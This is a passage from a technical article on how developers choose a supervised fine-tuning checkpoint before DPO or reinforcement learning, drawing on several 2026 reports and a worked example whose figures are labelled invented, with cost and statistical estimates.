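This kind of trial can reverse an earlier ranking. Limiting the length difference between preferred and rejected answers made the DPO model more concise but lowered its scores, especially in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the concise model was ahead of the initially higher-scoring one, which tended to become unstable or get worse earlier in training. The researchers suspect that short answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in the 7-billion-parameter runs. Even the score after DPO may therefore not identify the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

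*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives an explicit rule for choosing an SFT checkpoint, based on pass@k and the length of the model's attempts. The researchers checked the rule by starting reinforcement learning from epochs 1, 8 and 16 of a 30-billion-parameter model. Epoch 16 had a higher pass@1 than epoch 8 but failed as a starting point. They think the model had begun to copy its teacher's mistakes and to write very improbable tokens more often, which made further training difficult.

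The same idea works one stage earlier. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a model that receives extra pretraining on operations research, the mathematics of planning and optimization, before SFT. To decide whether the extra pretraining is worthwhile, the researchers run SFT both with and without it and compare the results:

$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} = S_{\text{pretraining + SFT}} - S_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $S$ is the test score after SFT. They prefer a checkpoint with a positive difference on their main tests, a lower loss on operations research text, and little damage to general ability.

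### Reports that give no rule

Some detailed reports don't explain how the developers chose their SFT checkpoint. *Mellum 2* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a JetBrains coding model trained with three epochs of SFT and then RLVR. It gives the learning rate, batch size and number of GPUs for SFT, but no rule for selecting a checkpoint. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, explains in detail how the team built its SFT data but not how it chose the SFT model for the next stage. It also mentions adding successful answers from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data, so trial runs can help improve SFT as well as choose between checkpoints.

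Two reports are too few to show how common this omission is. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats checkpoint selection as a separate part of managing reinforcement learning, alongside choosing and preparing the model. It also describes merging a checkpoint with the base model and resetting selected neurons to repair the effects of too much SFT.

### Five checkpoints with nearly equal scores

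In *Paritok-4B*, Shi and Chen (2026) describe a choice of checkpoint that their published scores don't determine. Their model shortens the files and command outputs that a coding agent sends to a larger model. They trained it with SFT and no subsequent preference learning, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. They tested the last five checkpoints on 100 segments of text from unfamiliar code repositories.

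| Checkpoint | Agreement with the teacher on what to drop | Size after compression | Similarity to the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,800 | 47% | 23.3% | 30.1 |
| Step 2,000 (released) | 49% | 23.6% | 34.2 |
| Step 2,200 | 50% | 22.1% | 33.2 |
| Step 2,400 | 49% | 23.1% | 34.4 |
| Step 2,538 (last) | 50% | 25.0% | 34.8 |

Step 2,200 was marginally the best overall, and Shi and Chen say that anyone repeating their comparison would choose it. They released step 2,000 instead because it was the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on real workloads. The last checkpoint imitated the teacher's wording most closely but compressed the text least.

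Testing on real workloads was sensible because the scores couldn't distinguish the checkpoints. With 100 segments, the agreement figures have margins of error of about ±10 points. But four tests can't reliably distinguish similar checkpoints either. If five equally good checkpoints each had an independent one-in-five chance of passing all four tests, there would be a 41% chance that exactly one passed.

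Shi and Chen also rejected the last checkpoint partly because it compressed segments marked as protected more than those marked as recent. This reason is weaker than their others, because their own audit found the same slight reversal in the training answers, so the checkpoint may have learned it from the data.

### Narrowing four checkpoints to two

The evidence supports each of the following steps separately, but nobody has shown that the whole sequence beats a simpler one. Suppose a developer has four checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter chat model and plans to run DPO next. Three come from the same SFT run, after one, two and three epochs. The fourth is the final checkpoint of a two-epoch run with a smaller learning rate. The results in the table are invented.

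| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 (last) | Small learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that never stop | 12% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | – | 49% | 52% | 50% |
| Harmful requests refused | – | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused | – | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Correct answers abandoned under pushback | – | 31% | 33% | 30% |
| Median reward | – | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
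| Best reward among 16 answers | – | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Win rate between the two models after trial DPO | – | – | 44% | 56% |
| The same comparison on fresh prompts | – | – | 46% | 54% |

The developer first runs 500 scripted prompts on each checkpoint to find broken models. The epoch 1 checkpoint often fails to stop, so the developer checks the chat template and length limit, then reads 50 of the failures. These checks confirm that the fault is real, and the developer rejects the checkpoint. If all four checkpoints had failed the same way, the training or test code would more likely have been the cause. The developer doesn't rank the remaining checkpoints by small differences in their scripted scores, because training that raised Tülu 3's instruction-following scores also made its answers less helpful.

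The three remaining checkpoints answer the same 800 prompts with the same sampling settings. A judge from a model family that wrote none of the SFT answers compares each answer with the fixed opponent's, in both orders. If the checkpoints' results correlate at 0.5, the margin of error on the difference between two win rates is about ±3.5 points. The largest difference is 3 points, so all three remain. At the price Soumik reported, the 2,400 comparisons cost about $2.40.

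The developer sets limits for safety and honesty before looking at the results. A checkpoint must refuse at least 85% of harmful requests and no more than 10% of harmless ones. All three checkpoints pass comfortably on 400 requests of each kind, but they also abandon about 30% of their correct answers when a user objects. Choosing a different checkpoint won't fix this, so the developer looks for the cause in the SFT data and checks that the preference data doesn't reward giving in.

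These results don't guarantee a safe final model. In *Mellum 2*, the instruct model gave harmful answers to 8.4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench after SFT and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. The training prompts mainly covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, with no separate safety category. The developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests after DPO.

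The next step compares the variety of the checkpoints' answers. Each checkpoint generates 16 answers to each of 300 prompts, and a reward model scores them. The small-learning-rate checkpoint's top answers score highest, but its median score is no higher than the others'. An independent judge should confirm on a sample that these top answers are better than typical ones. If the next stage were RLVR, pass@k with a large $k$ would be the better measure. Variety matters less for DPO on answers from other models, which is a reason not to make the final decision at this step.

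The developer drops epoch 2 because epoch 3 has better current quality and the small-learning-rate checkpoint's best answers are better. Epoch 3 remains the default. Keeping the last checkpoint of the usual run requires no selection, so an alternative should have to outperform it.

Generating these answers takes little compute for a chat model. Kojic and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter model at about 4,300 output tokens a second on one GPU under heavy load. At that speed, the 14,400 answers in the variety test take about 22 minutes if they average 400 tokens. Reasoning models write longer answers. Olmo 3's averaged 14,628 tokens during reinforcement learning, and at that length the test would take about 14 hours at the same speed.

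### Testing the last two with short DPO runs

The developer now runs DPO from both finalists on the same 20,000 pairs, a tenth of the real preference dataset. The developer tries two learning rates for each finalist, since a setting that suits one may not suit the other, and uses 400 prompts to choose the better rate for each. The two resulting models are then compared on 800 other prompts. The model that began from the small-learning-rate checkpoint wins 56% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

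The evidence for this step comes from the learning-rate experiments, where a small lead after SFT grew much larger after DPO. But a short trial can still lead developers to choose the wrong starting checkpoint. Olmo 3's scores on AlpacaEval and on logic puzzles rose until DPO had used about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stopped improving or fell, while its score on one mathematics test was still rising at that point. A trial with 20,000 pairs can't show where either checkpoint's scores will peak. Comparing the models halfway through the trial as well as at the end helps a little, since a shrinking lead is a reason to train for longer before deciding.

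Olmo 3's figures give a rough upper limit on the cost of DPO trials. A full DPO run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or 1,152 GPU-hours. Four runs on a tenth of the data would take about 460 GPU-hours and cost $920, compared with $74,000 for the team's four SFT runs. An 8-billion-parameter chat model would need much less GPU time. Reinforcement learning trials usually cost more because the model must generate new answers throughout training.

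The last step is to compare the two trial models on 1,220 fresh prompts, which is enough to detect a true win rate of 54% four times out of five. Before running the comparison, the developer decides to switch from the epoch 3 checkpoint to the small-learning-rate checkpoint only if the 95% interval excludes 50%. The win rate is 54%, with an interval of 51.2% to 56.8%, so the full DPO run starts from the small-learning-rate checkpoint. The win rate is lower than the 56% measured in the trial, as is common after selection.

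People also judge 200 of these pairs, chosen at random, at about $5 each. The total of about $1,000 is more than the trial training costs. The human verdicts have a margin of error of about ±7 points, so they can expose a large bias in the judge but can't confirm a lead of four points. Having people judge all 1,220 pairs would cost about $6,100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how expensive the full preference stage is and how many people will use the model.

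### When keeping the last checkpoint is reasonable

Chang and colleagues found no reliable gain from choosing a checkpoint by its answers instead of keeping the last one. Their result applies to the quality of the SFT model itself, in fairly short runs with a steadily falling learning rate. For a similar run, the last checkpoint is a sensible default if it passes the scripted and safety tests. A developer who plans to release the SFT model without further training has even less reason to run the rest of the procedure.

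The last checkpoint can also be a good default when preference learning follows. Li and colleagues note in their study of vulnerability detection that general chat projects typically start preference learning after only one or two epochs of SFT, so even the last checkpoint is lightly trained. In their own task, the last checkpoint was also the best starting point, despite five epochs of SFT.

The default is riskier after many passes through a small dataset, especially if accuracy on one attempt is rising while the best of many attempts gets worse. Comparing the last checkpoint with one from early in the run is a quick way to check for this. If the two have similar variety and similar scores, more checkpoints from the same run are unlikely to help much, and a second SFT run with a smaller learning rate may be a better use of the remaining budget.
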